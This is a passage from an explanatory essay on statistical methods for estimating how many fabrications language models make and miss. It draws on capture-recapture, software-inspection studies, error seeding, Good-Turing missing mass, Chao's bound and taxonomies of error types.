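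The reviewers report the same 40, 30 and 12 as before, so the estimate is still 100, but they have missed 142 errors instead of 42. Their lists overlap mainly because they both notice the easy errors. Adding another thousand errors that neither reviewer could recognise wouldn't change the estimate. This is a serious problem if the reviewers are two language models with similar training, since both may accept the same plausible study.

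The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on doses and the other on references, they may share only 3 errors, and the formula gives 400. If they share none, the formula gives no estimate. The estimate also rises if the reviewers word the same error differently and nobody notices the match. If this happens with 4 of the 12 shared errors, the overlap falls to 8 and the estimate rises to 150.

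### What software engineers learned from it

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain in a program. They first applied it to the defects that testers found, and in the early 1990s to inspections, in which several people separately read a document and list its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on documents that set out what a program should do. The documents contained 15 to 29 known defects, which developers had made in earlier work and the researchers had put back. Six to eight NASA software professionals read each document. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number.

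The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method met the researchers' standard of a median error of at most 20% and no wild estimates. They recommended the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but with three inspectors even its median estimate was 27% too low. Other methods came closer on average but sometimes failed badly, and one estimate from a team of three was 15 times the true number. In *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, Briand, El Emam and Freimut used a smaller set of these documents. The two-reviewer formula gave no result for 29% of pairs, presumably because those pairs had found no defect in common.

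Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, that the method underestimates the number of defects. They proposed a correction that separates defects by how many inspectors found them. According to Briand and colleagues, one version of the correction still underestimated the number in their experiment, and another overestimated it.

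Most of these tests used documents with a known number of defects. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects* (Walia and Carver, 2008) used requirements documents from a student project, with the defects the students had made. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, so a tester can't assume that the true number is higher than the estimate. *The Effect of the Number of Defects on Estimates*, by the same researchers, found that the estimates are usable only when a document has at least 10 to 23 defects, depending on the method. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found that most studies had evaluated the method and that engineers still needed experience applying it.

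For fabrications, this suggests using at least four checkers who differ from one another, and using the estimate to decide whether to check again or stop, as software engineers intended. I would not trust it to rank two models, since their estimates could differ because the checkers catch the same errors more often in one model's output than in the other's.

### Planting errors to test a reviewer

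A single reviewer is enough if the tester plants some errors first. Suppose the tester plants 50 errors and the reviewer finds 40 of them, along with 60 natural ones. The reviewer's detection rate on the planted errors is 80%, so the estimated total of natural errors is 60 ÷ 0.8 = 75. This is the two-reviewer formula with the list of planted errors in place of one reviewer's list. Harlan Mills proposed planting errors in software for this purpose in 1972.

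The estimate is right only if planted and natural errors are equally easy to find. If the reviewer in the example finds only 40% of natural errors, there are 150 rather than the estimated 75. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument by Musa and others that planted software defects are much easier to find, because it is hard to make them resemble natural ones.

Planted fabrications may be easier to find for similar reasons. Someone who changes a dose in one sentence may leave a later sentence that contradicts it, whereas a model that gets the dose wrong will probably repeat the error throughout. People also plant the kinds of error they already know about. But planted errors can be harder to find if the tester discards any that look unnatural, as Farrow and colleagues did. A planted error may also be the only fault in a good answer, without the muddle that sometimes surrounds natural errors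 and makes a reviewer suspicious.

Testers can make planted errors more like real ones by using errors that models actually made, much as researchers in the NASA experiment put back real defects. But they can plant only errors that somebody has noticed, so the sample leaves out any that everyone has missed.

### The chance that the next error is new

Capture-recapture estimates how many errors remain in answers that already exist. A tester who wants to reuse a list of errors needs to know how often a model will make one that isn't on it. This chance is the missing mass, and the usual way to estimate it is a formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, known as Good-Turing:

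missing mass ≈ number of errors seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose testers observe 200 errors, counting repeats, and 120 of them occurred only once. The next error then has about a 120 ÷ 200 = 60% chance of being new.

We can see why by setting aside each of the 200 observations in turn and looking for the same error among the other 199. We find no match for 120 of them, so the error set aside would have been new 60% of the time. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA*, a paper on estimation from small samples, that the formula's average error is at most 1 divided by the number of observations, or half a percentage point here. A single estimate can be further off by chance. The formula also does badly with very small samples. If five observations are all different, the estimated chance of a new error is 100%, although the sixth could easily be a repeat.

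The coverage of a list follows directly from the missing mass. A list of the errors in this sample would cover about 40% of the next errors from the same source. If the models fabricate in 10% of their claims, about 6% of claims will contain a fabrication that is not on the list.

### How many different errors are there?

The 200 observations might consist of 150 distinct errors: 120 seen once, 20 seen twice and 10 seen four times each. The statistician Anne Chao published a formula in 1984 for the smallest total that is consistent with such counts:

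minimum total ≈ distinct errors seen + (errors seen once)² ÷ (2 × errors seen twice)

This gives 150 + 120² ÷ 40 = 510, so at least 360 more errors probably exist.

The reasoning starts by assuming that every error is equally likely and fairly rare. If each error turns up λ times on average, the number seen once is λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice is λ ÷ 2 times the number seen once. Here 20 errors were seen twice and 120 were seen once, so λ ÷ 2 is one sixth and λ is one third. The number never seen is therefore three times 120, or 360. If some errors are rarer than others, more will have gone unseen, so the true total is higher.

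The bound is an estimate and can change a lot. If the other figures in the formula stayed the same, the bound would be 630 with 15 errors seen twice instead of 20, and 438 with 25.

### When the possible errors have no limit

A model could invent any number of study titles, so the total number of possible fabrications may be infinite. Chao's lower bound of 510 is still correct in that case, but it is not very informative. The missing mass always lies between 0 and 1, however many errors are possible.

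Two models can rank in opposite orders on the two figures. Suppose that three errors account for 99.9% of those one model makes, and the rest are drawn from infinitely many others. A list of those three would cover nearly all its errors. Another model picks at random among the 11,999 wrong steroid regimens from the first section, so a list of 150 would cover only about 1.3% of its next errors. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *The Architecture of Errors*. They argue that no finite set of fixes can handle every kind of error in an unbounded domain, but accept that the infinitely many kinds left over may together be very rare.

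The missing mass also depends on when two fabrications count as the same. A made-up Lisbon study of 2,140 patients and a made-up Lisbon study of 2,150 could count as one error or two. If testers sorted the 200 observations into a dozen broad types and saw every type at least twice, the estimated missing mass would fall from 60% to zero, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. A sensible rule is to treat two errors as the same if one entry in the answer key would catch both. Under this rule, the 60% estimate applies to a key that lists specific fabrications, and the zero estimate applies to a key of broad items, provided the grader can apply those items.

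The estimate depends just as much on the choice of prompts. If testers ask 200 different questions once each, nearly every specific error will be new, because different questions produce different errors. If they ask ten questions twenty times each, more errors will repeat. Testers can use the first design to estimate what will happen on further questions, and the second to estimate what will happen when the same questions are asked again. Both estimates apply only to the models tested.

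### Estimating what a model has not yet said

Researchers have applied these methods to language models, though mainly to count things other than fabrications. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how many mathematical theorems and human diseases a model could name. For theorems, they sent the same prompt 30,000 times, asking for 20 names each time. They discarded names they couldn't find in reference works, merged names that led to the same web page, and counted how often each remaining theorem appeared. From those counts they estimated how many more theorems would appear if they sent 100 times as many requests.

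The basic formula for such a forecast uses all the counts. Let t be the size of the next batch compared with the sample, and let n₁, n₂ and so on be the number of items seen once, twice and so on:

new items = t × n₁ − t² × n₂ + t³ × n₃ − t⁴ × n₄ + …

For the 150 errors above, the plain estimator predicts 120 − 20 − 10 = 90 new errors from another 200 observations (t = 1). For another 600 (t = 3), it predicts 360 − 180 − 810 = −630, which is impossible. The powers of t magnify small chance variations in the counts, which is why Li and colleagues say the plain estimator has "extremely high variance". They use a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms. With one of the settings they considered, it predicts about 180 new errors from the same 600 observations.

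The forecasts changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. Across nine models, between 19% and 84% of the estimated total had already appeared. When the researchers hid part of their data and predicted it from the rest, the predictions were close. However, those checks extended the sample by at most three times, while the published totals extend it by 100 times, so the evidence for those totals is much weaker. Clearer instructions, requests for more names at once and more random word choice all raised the totals.

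The study estimates how much a model knows, because its second step removes false answers. Researchers could run the same procedure on the discarded names to estimate how many theorems a model would invent. Merging duplicate names would be harder, since an invented theorem has no web page to show that two names refer to it. Each missed match would add to the count of errors seen once and inflate the estimated missing mass.

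Two papers from 2026 use missing mass to judge a single answer. Their methods sample several replies to the same question, group them by meaning, and estimate how varied the replies would be if sampling continued. High variety is a sign that the model may be wrong. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the number of distinct meanings in 100 replies per question as its standard and tried to estimate that number from fewer replies. With five replies, counting the meanings seen was off by 4.2 on average, Good-Turing by 3.7 and the paper's own method by 2.9. The differences were smaller with 50 replies.

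A better count of meanings didn't always help detect wrong answers. With five replies, Pan and colleagues' method detected them best on average, but with ten, a simpler score that ignored unseen meanings did slightly better. In McCabe and Huang's tests on five models and six sets of questions, a variant of their method came third among the detectors they compared. Neither paper estimates the number of unseen errors, because a meaning the model hasn't yet expressed may be the right answer.

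### Do lists of error types ever become complete?

If specific fabrications are too numerous to list, testers might still hope to list all the types. Published lists of language models' errors are short. Arbuzov and colleagues compare one with 17 categories, from at least 10,000 failures by 83 models, with a list of 15 to 20 categories of mathematical error, from about 300,000 failures. Lists for programming errors have 8 to 12. They propose that within one field of use, the number of categories grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined:

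categories found ≤ A + σ × ln(failures examined)

Here A and σ are constants for the field. Setting A to zero and fitting the formula to the 17 categories gives a σ of about 1.85. If the number of categories follows this curve, finding five more would take about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more about 220 times as many.

The number of different words in a text grows faster than this, roughly as a power of the text's length. If error categories grew with the square root of the number of failures, going from 17 to 22 categories would take only about 1.7 times as many failures. The published lists can't show which curve is right, because each gives only the final number of categories and not how that number grew. Arbuzov and colleagues concede that their figures are "endpoint counts", not "discovery curves". The larger sample of failures didn't produce many more categories than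 the smaller one, but different people sorted different kinds of error, and the count depends on how finely they divided them. The people sorting may also have stopped at around 17 because a longer list would have been awkward to use.

Researchers could plot a discovery curve by drawing random sets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 failures from one field and counting the categories in each. The people sorting the failures would have to be free to add categories, because with a fixed list of 17 the count could never exceed 17. Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has published such a curve for language models' errors.

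The same data would give the missing mass for types, which is the chance that the next failure needs a new category. If 2 of the 10,000 failures were each the only one in its category, that chance would be about 0.02%. The estimate would hold only for the models and tasks in the sample, and a model that can use new tools may fail in ways that no earlier model could.
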